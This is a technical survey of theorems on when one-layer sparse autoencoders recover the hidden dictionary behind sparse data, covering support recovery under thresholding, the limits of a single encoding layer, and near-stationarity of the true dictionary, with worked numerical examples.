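# When shallow autoencoders provably recover the features behind sparse data

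## Sparse data, a one-layer autoencoder and what counts as recovery

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input while only a few of its hidden units are active at a time. Researchers train SAEs on data in which they suspect every point is a sum of a few vectors from a large unknown collection. If they are right, the trained network's weights may be those vectors. SAEs are best known for their use in interpreting language models, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early example. In this use, the data points are the model's internal activations, and each vector in the collection should stand for one concept. The problem of finding the collection from the sums alone is much older and is known as sparse coding or dictionary learning.

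Whether training finds the vectors is a mathematical question, at least for data that really have this form. Since 2017, several groups have proved partial answers. They make different assumptions and, less obviously, prove different kinds of statements.

### Data built from a few hidden vectors

Write a_1, ..., a_n for the hidden vectors, called features or atoms, each of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. Put them side by side as the columns of a d × n matrix A, the dictionary. A data point is then

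y = Ax = x_1 a_1 + ... + x_n a_n,

where the list of strengths x is the code. Most strengths are zero. The features with nonzero strength form the support of the data point, and s denotes how many there are. Some models add a little random noise to y.

The smallest interesting example has d = 2 and three features at 120° to each other: a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (−1/2, √3/2) and a_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2). Exactly one feature is active in each data point, with some positive strength. A plot of the data shows three rays leaving the origin, and the directions of the rays are the features.

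This dictionary is overcomplete (n is larger than d). The features are therefore linearly dependent, so y alone does not determine x. Here a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0, so a point with all three features active at equal strength is identical to a point with none. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can tell the two apart. Sparsity prevents this ambiguity when each point has only one active feature.

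It also helps if the features are well spread. The incoherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different features. Orthogonal features have μ = 0, and the triangle has μ = 1/2, which is very high by the standards of the theorems. (Many papers write the same quantity as μ/√d.)

### Order, scale and sign

Relabeling the features leaves the data Ax unchanged, and so does doubling a feature a_1 while halving its coefficient x_1. No method can undo such changes from the data alone, so recovery theorems don't require it. Fixing every feature at length 1 removes the ambiguity of scale, but the order and signs of the features remain arbitrary. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) expresses this as Ax = (A P⁻¹ D⁻¹)(D P x), where P is any permutation matrix and D is any diagonal matrix with entries ±1.

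Non-negative codes, in which every x_i is zero or positive, also remove the sign ambiguity, because replacing a_1 by −a_1 would require a negative strength. In the plane, they give three rays, whereas signed codes would give six, with a_1 and −a_1 describing the same line equally well. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, argue that the restriction suits language models, since the opposite of a concept's direction would often mean something different or even contradictory.

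When codes are sparse, two quite different dictionaries rarely generate the same data. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that the dictionary is typically unique up to relabelling and rescaling, and that this also holds with noise. Chen and colleagues prove a version in which even the number of features is unknown. They assume non-negative codes with a bounded number of active features, strengths that are not too small on average, and low incoherence. They also need any two features to occur together rarely: among the data points that contain a_i, the share that also contain a_j must be far below 1/√n. Any other dictionary that meets the same conditions and generates the same data then agrees with A, except that several of its columns may combine to make one feature, which interpretability researchers call feature splitting.

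These results establish that there is a right answer to look for. They involve no autoencoder, and an algorithm may still miss the answer.

Recovery means that for every feature, some unit of the trained network has a weight vector pointing in nearly the same direction. Some authors measure closeness by distance and others by cosine; for vectors of length 1, a distance of δ corresponds to a cosine of 1 − δ²/2. Theorems typically bound the distance or show that the cosine approaches 1 as the dimension grows, while experimenters pick a cut-off. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) requires a cosine of 0.95, which is a distance of about 0.32 and an angle of 18°. Spare units that match no feature do not count against a network, because the test checks only that each feature has a matching unit.

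### The autoencoder

The network has M hidden units. Unit m has a weight vector w_m, a bias b_m and an output vector u_m. It turns the input into a number,

z_m = σ(w_m · y + b_m),

and the network's output is ŷ = z_1 u_1 + ... + z_M u_M. Computing the z's is the job of the encoder, and adding up the output vectors is the job of the decoder. With tied weights u_m = w_m, so that a single vector both detects a direction and rebuilds it. With untied weights the two can differ. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, leave them untied and take the decoder's vectors as the features. Many SAEs also subtract a fixed vector from the input and add it back at the end, which centres the data.

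The function σ decides which units are active, and three choices recur:

- ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, σ(z) = max(z, 0). A negative bias then acts as a threshold, at a price: with b_m = −0.2, a unit whose feature is present at strength 1 outputs 0.8.
- The hard threshold leaves z alone if |z| exceeds a cut-off and otherwise outputs zero. It does not shrink what it passes, and it lets large negative values through, so it suits signed codes. Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, analyse both this function and ReLU.
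- TopK keeps the K largest values for each data point and sets the rest to zero.

Training lowers the squared reconstruction error ½‖y − ŷ‖², averaged over the data. Most proofs use the population loss, which is the average over the whole distribution, as if there were infinitely many samples. SAEs for language models often add an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of ‖w_m‖ z_m, which pushes towards few active units. The penalty also makes the recovered strengths too small, which is called shrinkage.

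In the triangle example, three tied ReLU units with zero bias can reconstruct the data exactly with at least two different sets of weights. If the weights are the three features, the input a_1 gives weighted inputs of 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the output is a_1 and the error is zero. The weights can also point the opposite way, as −√2 a_1, −√2 a_2 and −√2 a_3. On the input a_1, the first unit then outputs zero and the other two each output √2/2, so the network returns −a_2 − a_3, which equals a_1. The error is zero on every data point, although each weight vector lies 60° from the nearest feature.

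A perfect reconstruction therefore does not show that the network found the features, even in an example this small. Sparsity distinguishes the two solutions here. The reversed weights use two units per data point while the features use one, and at strength 1 the L1 penalty is 2λ for the reversed weights and λ for the features. Under TopK with K = 1, the reversed network would reconstruct a_1 no better than a network that always outputs zero.

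### From image patches to language models

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) set out to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places and angles. They modelled an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, and minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many weights. On photographs of natural scenes, the vast majority of the 192 functions they learned were localised and oriented, much like the cells' receptive fields. On artificial images composed of known parts, the algorithm found the parts from random starting points. Proofs that a method must succeed came well over a decade later. An algorithm from 2012 handled dictionaries with n no larger than d, and in 2014 several groups covered incoherent overcomplete ones, though some of their algorithms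 were impractically slow. In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) then analysed the kind of heuristic that had long worked in practice, which alternates between estimating the codes from the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary. They proved that it succeeds for s up to the order of 1/(μ log d), close to the known limit for incoherent dictionaries.

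An autoencoder computes the code more crudely than Olshausen and Field did. They solved an optimisation problem for every image, whereas the encoder does one matrix multiplication and applies σ. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, began the theory of this simpler method by showing that the loss is almost flat around the true dictionary, and Nguyen and colleagues proved convergence from nearby starting points in 2019. Interest grew sharply in 2023, when researchers applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models. Bricken and colleagues trained them on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and extracted between 512 and 131,072 features. They had also tried classical dictionary-learning methods, but preferred the SAE because it scales and because a stronger method might find features that the language model itself cannot access.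 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* ends with the distant goal of a complete list of a model's features, which could help rule out dangerous behaviour. Such a list would be of little use if training can return the wrong vectors and still reconstruct the data well. Chen and colleagues' 2025 theorem on training from random weights was a response to the lack of guarantees.

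### Four kinds of guarantee

Authors in this field prove four different things about the true dictionary:

- Near-stationarity: when the weights equal the features, the gradient of the loss is almost zero, so gradient descent started there would hardly move. Rangamani and colleagues prove this.
- Local convergence: training that starts close to the features moves closer, down to some small remaining error. Arora and colleagues prove it for their algorithm, and Nguyen and colleagues for the tied autoencoder.
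- Convergence from random weights: training from a random start ends with at least one unit on every feature. Chen and colleagues prove it for a modified training rule.
- Optimality: no other weights give a lower loss than the features do. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has a theorem of this type, for data so sparse that almost every point has a single active feature and for features with no positive inner products. The triangle meets both conditions.

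It is tempting to rank these from weak to strong. That does not work.

The gradient can be tiny where the loss is large. If all the weights in the triangle example are zero, the network outputs zero and the loss is large, but the gradient is exactly zero. Maxima and saddle points have zero gradient too. Rangamani and colleagues bound the gradient throughout a small ball around the dictionary, so the loss is nearly flat there, but the bound doesn't show whether the ball contains a minimum. Their simulations suggest that it contains a local minimum, but they have not proved this.

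Local convergence does settle the tilt, but only for weights that start close to the features. Nguyen and colleagues need every unit to start within a distance of order 1/log d of its feature. With d = 1,024 that is 0.14, before multiplying by an unspecified small constant. Random initialisation is much too far away. A random unit vector in that space has a best inner product of about 0.12 with 16,384 random features, so it is about 1.33 from the closest one, almost as far as the 1.41 between orthogonal vectors. Their theorem also doesn't give near-stationarity. Their procedure replaces the gradient with an approximation, rescales the weights after each step and, with ReLU, shrinks the biases on a fixed schedule, so the point where it settles need not be stationary for the loss with its biases held fixed.

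Chen and colleagues prove a theorem for training from random weights, the case that matters in practice, but it requires a network with far more units than there are features. The theorem shows that at least one unit learns each feature. It does not cover where the remaining units go, and hence how well the whole network reconstructs the data. The proof also lets the network's output scale shrink to zero, so that each unit trains as though the others were absent. It does not involve minimisers of the full reconstruction loss.

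A proof that the true features are optimal does not show that training will find them. Plascencia ran 200 independently initialised fits on synthetic data in which some features occur only alongside others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no fit recovered the dictionary, and Plascencia infers that trained SAEs need not reach the minima that theorists study. Nor does showing that the true dictionary is a minimum show that every minimum is the true dictionary, a distinction that *Dictionary Identification* draws for a related L1 objective. In the triangle, with plain squared error, both the features and the reversed vectors attain the minimum.

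An exact minimiser of a smooth loss has zero gradient, so an optimality result implies a zero-gradient result when both concern the same loss and the same data. The results so far do not meet this condition, because the optimality theorem above has no bias and one active feature at a time, while Rangamani and colleagues use a negative bias and let the number of active features grow with n.

### A reference case

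Most of these theorems are asymptotic: they hold once d or n is large enough, with constants that nobody computes. An example with d = 1,024 and n = 16,384 gives a sense of the sizes involved. Each feature is a vector of random Gaussian numbers scaled to length 1, as in the simulations Rangamani and colleagues ran with d = 100. Each data point uses s = 3 features chosen at random, each with strength 1.

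The sizes are realistic. Chen and colleagues put the activation dimension of leading language models between 1,024 and 4,096, and the synthetic benchmark in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. But three active features is fairly low, which makes recovery easier.

Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an inner product of typical size 1/√d, here 1/32, or about 0.03. The largest inner product among the 134 million pairs of features is much bigger, about 0.19 by the usual estimate √(2 ln N / d), where N is the number of pairs. A typical draw gives a slightly lower value, near 0.18, so μ = 0.19 is a reasonable working figure. Choosing the features more carefully could lower μ, but by the Welch bound, no set of 16,384 unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions has μ below 0.03.

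Each feature appears in about one data point in 5,500. Of the points that contain a given feature, about one in 8,200 also contains a second given feature. The reference case easily meets Chen and colleagues' condition for a unique answer, which requires a rate far below 1/√n, or one in 128. Arora and colleagues' sparsity limit is stricter. With μ = 0.19 and d = 1,024, 1/(μ log d) is 0.76, which is less than one active feature. This doesn't show that recovery fails here, because the formula includes an unknown constant and depends on the single worst pair of features, and their theorem also assumes that n is at most a constant multiple of d.

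Suppose the network has the correct features, with one tied ReLU unit on each and every bias at zero. In the triangle this reconstructed the data exactly, because all the inner products between features were negative. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a general formula for the case where only one feature is active. The error is the sum of the contributions from all the other units whose features have a positive inner product with the active one. In the reference case that is about half of the 16,384 units. Each typically contributes only a few hundredths, but the contributions share a component along y, so they add up. The output is roughly nine times y, plus noise. With zero bias, the correct features reconstruct the data very badly, and nearly all of the error comes from units whose features are absent.

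## How a thresholded layer reads off which features are present

In the reference case with zero bias, the correct features reconstruct the data badly because thousands of units activate even though their features are absent. A negative bias or a hard threshold can turn those units off. Rangamani et al. and Nguyen et al. both begin their analyses of tied weights by proving that this can be done without turning off the units whose features are present. The active units then match the support of the data point, a result called support recovery. Because it concerns only the encoder, it holds for any training loss.

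### Signal and cross-talk

Suppose unit i has a weight vector w_i close to the feature a_i. Before the bias, its input is

w_i · y = (w_i · a_i) x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · a_j) x_j.

The first term is approximately the strength of the unit's own feature, because w_i · a_i is close to 1. The sum is the cross-talk, which is the unit's only input when its feature is absent. A threshold correctly detects whether the feature is present if it lies above every input a unit can receive when its feature is absent and below every input it can receive when its feature is present.

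Take the simplest version, with weights exactly equal to the features and every strength equal to 1. Each active feature adds at most μ to the cross-talk. With the feature absent, the input is at most sμ. With the feature present, it is at least 1 − (s − 1)μ. A safe threshold exists when the first number is below the second, which means

(2s − 1)μ < 1.

This is also the classical condition under which incoherence alone guarantees that a data point has only one code with s or fewer active features. If the smallest strength is a and the largest is b, the right-hand side becomes a/b, so weak features are much harder to detect when strong ones are also active.

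In the reference case, μ = 0.19 gives the following worst-case inputs. The last column is the typical size of the cross-talk, √s/32.

| Active features s | Feature absent: input at most | Feature present: input at least | Typical cross-talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.90 | −0.71 | 0.10 |

With three active features, any threshold between 0.57 and 0.62 gets the support right on every possible data point. This guarantee fails with four active features, though the network might still work, because the calculation assumes that every pair of features interferes as much as the worst pair. For a typical unit, the three other features that interfere most contribute about 0.35 in total, rather than the 0.57 that the calculation assumes.

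### The theorem of 2017

Rangamani and colleagues allow the weights to be slightly wrong and the strengths to vary. Each weight vector lies within a distance δ of its feature. The strengths are non-negative and independent, lie between a and b, and have mean m1. The bias of every unit is −2·m1·s·(δ + μ). Then every unit whose feature is present is active, and a unit whose feature is absent is active with probability at most

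exp(−2·s·m1² / (b − a)²).

The proof first bounds the cross-talk coefficients w_i · a_j for j ≠ i. Each equals a_i · a_j + (w_i − a_i) · a_j, so its absolute value is at most μ + δ. A present feature's unit therefore receives at least (1 − δ)a − b·s·(δ + μ), which exceeds the threshold if a ≥ (b + 2·m1)(δ + μ)s/(1 − δ). This half of the proof involves no probability. The theorem's condition is asymptotic and requires both δ and μ to shrink somewhat faster than 1/s as n grows.

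For an absent feature, the proof uses a Chernoff bound on the cross-talk Z. For any θ > 0, Z exceeds a threshold t exactly when e^{θZ} exceeds e^{θt}, so Markov's inequality gives P(Z ≥ t) ≤ e^{−θt}·E[e^{θZ}]. Because the strengths are independent, the expectation splits into one factor per active feature. Because they are non-negative, replacing each coefficient by δ + μ can only increase the factors. Hoeffding's lemma then bounds each factor using only the mean and range of the strength. With the best choice of θ, the result is

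P(Z ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2(t − s·m1·(δ + μ))² / (s(δ + μ)²(b − a)²)).

The largest mean the cross-talk can have is s·m1·(δ + μ). If t is twice that, δ + μ cancels, leaving the stated probability.

The bound improves as s grows, even though more active features should create more cross-talk, because the threshold grows in proportion to s and the strengths average out better when there are more of them. A growing threshold would eventually suppress the features that are present too, but the condition on a rules this out.

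The theorem's guarantee is limited at realistic sizes for two reasons. First, the probability applies to one unit, so a guarantee for all n units at once needs a failure rate well below 1/n. In the largest simulation Rangamani and colleagues ran, with 4,096 features, strengths between 1 and 10 and only about two features active at a time, the bound on the failure rate is about 0.22 per unit. Second, the argument treats only the strengths as random. It assumes the inner products all take their largest possible value with the same sign, so nothing cancels between directions.

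In the reference case, the prescribed threshold is 2 × 3 × 0.19 = 1.14, which is higher than the strength of the features it should let through. The factor 2 absorbs random variation in the strengths. When all strengths are 1, there is no variation, so the simple calculation succeeds where the theorem does not apply. The paper's simulations used 0.3 instead of 2, and the network recovered a large fraction of the supports. The Chernoff step in the proof needs a factor above 1, so those simulations depended on cancellation that the proof ignores.

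### Three cases from 2019

Nguyen and colleagues treat the weight error more carefully. The error vector w_i − a_i has length δ. It can have an inner product of δ with one feature, but not with many nearly orthogonal features at once. They assume that n is at most a constant multiple of d and that the features do not crowd around a few directions (formally, a bound on the spectral norm of A). The squared inner products of the error with all the active features then add up to at most the order of δ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cross-talk is at most about

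b·√(s²μ² + sδ²).

The weight error now contributes δ√s, compared with δs in the earlier theorem. The incoherence still contributes sμ, and the non-negative cases require μ ≤ δ/s to keep that term small.

The theorem has three cases, all of which assume that δ is at most a small constant times 1/log d and that the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order 1/√d. The failure probability falls faster than any power of 1/d.

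- Signed codes with a hard threshold. The strengths have mean 0 and variance 1, and their sizes are at least a. With the cut-off at a/2 and no bias, the encoder recovers the support and the sign of every strength. The limits are s ≤ d/log d and μ ≤ 1/log² d.
- Non-negative codes with ReLU. The strengths lie between a and b. Any bias from −(1 − δ)a + bδ√s up to −bδ√s recovers the support, provided that s = O(1/δ²) and μ ≤ δ/s.
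- Non-negative codes with a hard threshold. The cut-off is a/2, the bias is zero, and the limits on s and μ are the same as for ReLU.

A bias below the upper end of the ReLU interval zeroes the units for absent features, and a bias above the lower end keeps the units for present features active. The interval is empty unless 2bδ√s < (1 − δ)a, which gives the limit s = O(1/δ²). With equal strengths, this condition allows eight or nine active features at δ = 0.14, the value of 1/log d in the reference case, and about 90 at δ = 0.05.

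The theorem still doesn't cover the reference case. With s = 3 and δ = 0.14, it requires μ to be below 0.05, about a quarter of the actual value.

Near δ = 1/log d, the limit on active features is on the order of log² d for non-negative codes, against d/log d for signed ones. The limits differ because signed strengths with mean zero cancel in the cross-talk, whereas non-negative strengths add up whenever the inner products share a sign. Nguyen and colleagues call the non-negative limit restrictive and suspect that it may come from their analysis. This limit matters for language models, where non-negative codes are the more natural assumption.

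One remedy is to subtract the average cross-talk. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, study an encoder whose weights are already the true dictionary, and choose the bias so that unit i computes ReLU(w_i · (y − E[y]) + E[x_i]). They assume non-negative codes with independent entries. They bound the probability that the code's average absolute error across units exceeds a given level, and find that incoherent features, weight vectors of length 1 and sparser codes all help recovery.

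Centring the data removes the mean of the cross-talk but not its fluctuations, so about half of the absent features' units would still be active in the reference case. The average error is a poor measure of this problem. It is about 0.02 in the reference case, whereas an encoder that always outputs zero has an average error of 0.0002, because nearly all the true strengths are zero. The ReLU bound as printed is also too strong. In the reference case, it implies that the error is almost certainly exactly zero, which is impossible with thousands of units wrongly active. These objections do not rule out centring, but the paper does not establish support recovery.

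### Every input or most inputs

Cross-talk as bad as the table's worst case is very rare. Inner products between random features are negative as often as positive, so they partly cancel, and typical cross-talk grows only like √s. With ten active features, thresholding fails in the worst case, but if the cross-talk is roughly Gaussian, a threshold of 0.5 puts all 16,384 units in the right state on all but about one in 300 data points.

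Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a result of this kind. The features are random unit vectors, the support is any set of s features fixed in advance, and the strengths are at most 1. Without noise, every strength read off by w_i · y is within ε of the truth, with failure probability at most p, if

d ≥ (2s/ε²) · ln(2n/p).

For the reference case with ε = 0.5 and p = 1%, the formula allows s up to 8. Vompa also compared a Gaussian approximation with simulations of 40,000 trials per combination of settings, and the two agreed closely where failures were rare.

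A guarantee for every input has to rule out far more possible failures. For one fixed support, the proof adds up the failure probabilities of n units, which puts ln n into the formula. With s = 10 and n = 16,384, there are about 4 × 10³⁵ possible supports. If the same sum runs over all of them, ln n becomes roughly s·ln n, and the required dimension grows like s² instead of s. An adversary can pick a unit and activate the features most closely aligned with it, a combination that a random data point almost never contains.

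The quadratic growth is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, if a linear readout must work on every s-sparse input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that reading off every feature linearly on all such inputs needs d of order at least (s²/log s)·log(n/s), and that s² log n is enough. The lower bound holds for any linear readout, not only the transposed dictionary, so untying the weights does not avoid it. It also holds for readouts with a threshold, a bias or an increasing activation function, as long as the task is to tell present features from absent ones.

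The proof uses the n × n matrix whose entry (i, j) is the response of readout i to feature j. Its rank is at most d. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank, so if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some readout has 2s different features that each interfere with it by more than 1/s. At least s of these interfere in the same direction, so activating them together pushes the readout to the wrong side of its threshold.

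Methods that solve an optimisation problem for each input need only about s·log(n/s) dimensions, even for a guarantee covering every input. For a million features with 100 active, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives about 920 dimensions for these methods and about 20,000 for linear readout, with the unknown constants set to 1. The constants matter, since Vompa's formula gives about 15,000 dimensions for the same n and s, with ε = 0.5 and p = 1%, although it covers only a support fixed in advance. A language model with 4,096 dimensions would fall well short of 15,000.

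The appropriate standard depends on the use. Training averages over many data points, so a few misread ones have little effect, and the theorems on training need only the weaker standard. That standard gives less protection to someone who later uses the code to interpret an unusual input, with features that seldom occur together. Even the weaker standard assumes that the directions of the features are unrelated to which features occur together. Vompa points out that related concepts such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, in which case the cross-talk is not random.

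### What a ReLU bias costs

A ReLU unit with threshold t also subtracts t from every strength it recovers. In the reference case with t = 0.5, the support is almost always right, but each strength of 1 comes out as about 0.5. The reconstruction is therefore about half of y, and the squared error is about a quarter of the squared length of y.

A smaller threshold reduces the error from shrinkage but wrongly activates more units. At t = 0.25, the squared error from shrinkage falls to about 6%, and about one data point in 30 has a wrongly active unit. At t = 0.17, the value given here by the factor of 0.3 from the 2017 simulations, shrinkage is small, but each data point has about 13 wrongly active units along with three correct ones.

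A decoder with its own weights can undo the shrinkage by scaling up its output vectors, but only if the strengths are all alike. If one feature has strength 1 and another 0.6, a threshold of t = 0.5 reduces them to 0.5 and 0.1, and no common scale factor restores both. Features weaker than 0.5 usually disappear.

The hard threshold avoids this shrinkage, and its only error is the cross-talk, about 0.04 in the reference case. Several newer SAE designs follow the same principle. Gated SAEs compute which units are active separately from how strongly they are active, and JumpReLU SAEs set values below a cut-off to zero and leave the rest unchanged. For ReLU, the shrinkage also obstructs the convergence proof. Nguyen and colleagues could not find a constant bias that gave both the right support and convergence, so their procedure shrinks the biases during training.

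### What a single layer cannot recover

Even with the best activation function, one layer cannot recover the feature strengths exactly. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* for every overcomplete dictionary, provided that at least two features can be active together. They use "amortisation gap" for the difference between what a fixed encoder achieves and what a separate optimisation for each input could achieve.

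To prove this, let R_ij be the input of unit i when only feature j is active, with strength 1. Exact recovery by ReLU units requires R_ii = 1, and R_ij ≤ 0 when i and j differ. When features i and j are both active with strength 1, unit i receives 1 + R_ij, because the encoder is linear up to the activation function. Unit i must output 1, so R_ij = 0. The same holds for every pair, so R is the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. But R is the product of an n × d matrix and a d × n matrix, so its rank is at most d, which is smaller than n.

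When strengths vary, neither a bias nor a hard threshold lets the encoder recover every code exactly. A unit that must reproduce every strength of its own feature needs a bias of zero, and a hard threshold passes the inputs of active units unchanged. This result requires that two features can be active together. In the triangle example, three units recovered every code exactly in two dimensions because only one feature was active at a time.

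O'Neill and colleagues give several reasons why this does not contradict the support-recovery theorems. Those theorems assume random codes and weights near the dictionary, and they accept approximate answers. The last reason matters most. The rank argument rules out recovering exact strengths, which neither support theorem promises. It does not rule out recovering the support, and with three active features the reference network can have the right support on every data point.

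O'Neill and colleagues measured this gap on synthetic data with 16 features, three of them active, in 8 dimensions. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true code and the recovered one. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with an additional hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the single-layer one, and optimising the code separately for each input did best. The main comparison used only about a thousand training points, but the gap between encoders was slightly wider in a larger test with 1,000 features and known codes. The researchers also trained both kinds of encoder on activations of the language model GPT-2. The deeper encoder's features were easier for another model to explain, with a median score of 0.83 against about 0.6 for the single-layer encoder. This weakens the objection that a stronger encoder would find less meaningful features.

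More layers can also correct the code repeatedly. Vompa's encoder starts from the TopK code, computes what the reconstruction misses, adjusts the code to correct for it, and again keeps only the largest values. On activations of the image model CLIP, 16 such rounds raised the explained variance from 70% to 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, they did not improve reconstruction, and they made the model's predictions worse when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. A different iterative method, which picks one feature at a time, reduced the damage to the predictions by more than half. How much a better encoder helps evidently depends on how the feature strengths are distributed.

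### Whether a wrong code spoils the dictionary

A network can find the right feature directions even if its units get the strengths wrong. In the reference case, the average of all data points that contain a given feature a_i is a_i plus twice the mean of the other features. The mean of 16,383 random unit vectors has a length of about 1/128, so this average lies within 0.02 of a_i. If the unit outputs every strength as 0.5 instead of 1, the length of an average weighted by its outputs may change, but its direction does not.

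Errors in the support are more dangerous than distorted strengths, because each feature is so rare that false activations can outnumber true ones even when they occur at a low rate. A threshold of t = 0.25 gives about one false activation for every hundred true ones. Lowering it to t = 0.17 gives about four false activations for every true one, though most are weak. The gradient analyses therefore start from the support and allow for distorted strengths.

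Arora and colleagues quantify how well a dictionary can be learned from inaccurate codes. Their algorithm estimates each code by a single thresholding step, and the resulting dictionary update is not the gradient of any function they know how to write down. They show that it suffices if the update points sufficiently towards the true dictionary, up to a fixed error. The estimated dictionary then improves by a constant factor at each step until it reaches a limit set by that error. With their simplest rule, the crude codes leave each feature at a distance of order √(s/d) from the true one. A modified update that removes the component along the feature being updated brings this distance below any power of 1/d without better codes.

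The other way to remove the error is to correct the codes. *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning* (2021) analyses networks that compute the code in many steps, and bounds the error of the dictionary's gradient by terms that include the current dictionary error and the bias of the code. It proves recovery of the dictionary once the code estimate is unbiased.

In trained SAEs, the dictionary seems to be a larger problem than the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested networks on combinations of features that had not occurred together in training. They kept a trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that solves for the sparse code of each input separately. This did not close the performance gap. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly at every scale they tried, and the directions in the learned dictionaries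 were substantially wrong.

The results of O'Neill and colleagues are consistent with this. When neither the codes nor the dictionary was known, optimising the codes using the SAE's dictionary scored about the same as the SAE itself. Sparse coding, which learned its own dictionary, scored over 10% higher.

Neither experiment shows whether the crude encoder made the learned dictionary worse during training. In tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, dictionary learning that ran FISTA throughout training found better dictionaries than SAEs on small problems, which suggests that code quality matters. But it also failed when there were many features, so accurate codes at every step are not enough.

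## Why the true dictionary is almost a stationary point

When the active units match the features that are present, the gradient of the reconstruction loss is simple enough to work out by hand. Rangamani and colleagues did this in 2017 and proved that the expected gradient is nearly zero when every weight vector is very close to its feature. *Benefits of Jointly Training Autoencoders* (2019) credits them with the first characterisation of the loss surface of autoencoder training. Their theorem is weaker than it sounds because much of the gradient's smallness comes from how rarely each feature appears.

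### The gradient of one unit

The network has one tied ReLU unit per feature, so M = n. Every unit has the same fixed bias −ε, which makes ε the threshold. With r = ŷ − y for the reconstruction error, the gradient of ½‖r‖² with respect to w_i is

(w_i · y − ε) r + (w_i · r) y if w_i · y > ε, and zero otherwise.

The gradient has two terms because the weights are tied. Changing w_i changes both what the unit adds to the output, which gives the term in r, and how strongly the unit responds, which gives the term in y.

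The gradient is hard to average over the data because it contains the condition w_i · y > ε, and r contains the same kind of condition for each of the other units. Rangamani and colleagues therefore define a proxy gradient that replaces "unit j is active" with "feature j is present" everywhere. This removes the thresholds and leaves only products of strengths. The proxy's average depends on the mean strength m1, the mean squared strength m2, and how often two or three features occur together.

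The proxy equals the true gradient on every data point whose support the network reads correctly. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two averages therefore differ by at most

√(E‖difference‖²) × √P(the support is wrong).

The left-hand factor grows at most like a power of n. The support theorem makes the other factor exponentially small, and the paper bounds it by exp(−s·m1² / (2(b − a)²)), where a and b are the smallest and largest strengths. The printed proof accounts only for errors in unit i, although r involves all n units. Adding up the failure probabilities of all n units fixes this but introduces another power of n.

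The exponential factor must shrink faster than every inverse power of n, so for strengths in a fixed range, s must grow faster than log n. With strengths spread evenly between 1 and 10, the factor drops below 1/4,096 only when s exceeds about 44.

### Pull, push and remainder

Suppose for a moment that feature i is the only one present and that the threshold is zero. Unit i then receives x_i (w_i · a_i), and the gradient works out as

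x_i² [ (w_i · a_i)² w_i − (2 − ‖w_i‖²)(w_i · a_i) a_i ].

At w_i = a_i both coefficients equal 1 and the gradient vanishes. The general proxy gradient has the same shape:

α w_i − β a_i + e.

Both α and β are approximately m2·s/n, since feature i is present in a fraction s/n of the data. Their difference, and the length of the remainder e, are negligible compared with m2·s/n as n grows. (The paper writes max{m1², m2}, but m2 is never the smaller of the two.)

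The theorem follows from writing the expression as α(w_i − a_i) + (α − β)a_i + e. The first term is small because w_i is close to a_i, and the other two are small by the previous step. The expected gradient of every unit is therefore o(m2·s/n), meaning that its ratio to m2·s/n tends to zero as n grows.

The theorem needs all of the following, with s = n^p:

- s grows more slowly than √n, so p < 1/2.
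- Every weight vector lies within δ of its feature, where δ is at most of order n^(−p−ν²) for some ν² > p. This makes δ much smaller than 1/s².
- The incoherence is μ = n^(−ξ) with ξ > p + ν², so μ is also much smaller than 1/s².
- The smallest strength a is at least of order b·n^(−ν²), and exp(s·m1² / (2(b − a)²)) grows faster than any power of n.
- All features are equally common, and so are all pairs of features. Rangamani and colleagues ask for uncorrelated strengths, but the Chernoff step behind the support theorem needs independent ones.
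- The threshold is ε = 2·m1·s·(δ + μ).

The most restrictive requirement is that s²μ be far below 1. In a dictionary with many more features than dimensions, μ can't fall much below 1/√d, so s has to stay below about d^(1/4). Ignoring constants, that is 5.7 for d = 1,024 and 8 for d = 4,096. The reference case doesn't meet the requirement, since s = 3 and μ = 0.19 give s²μ = 1.7.

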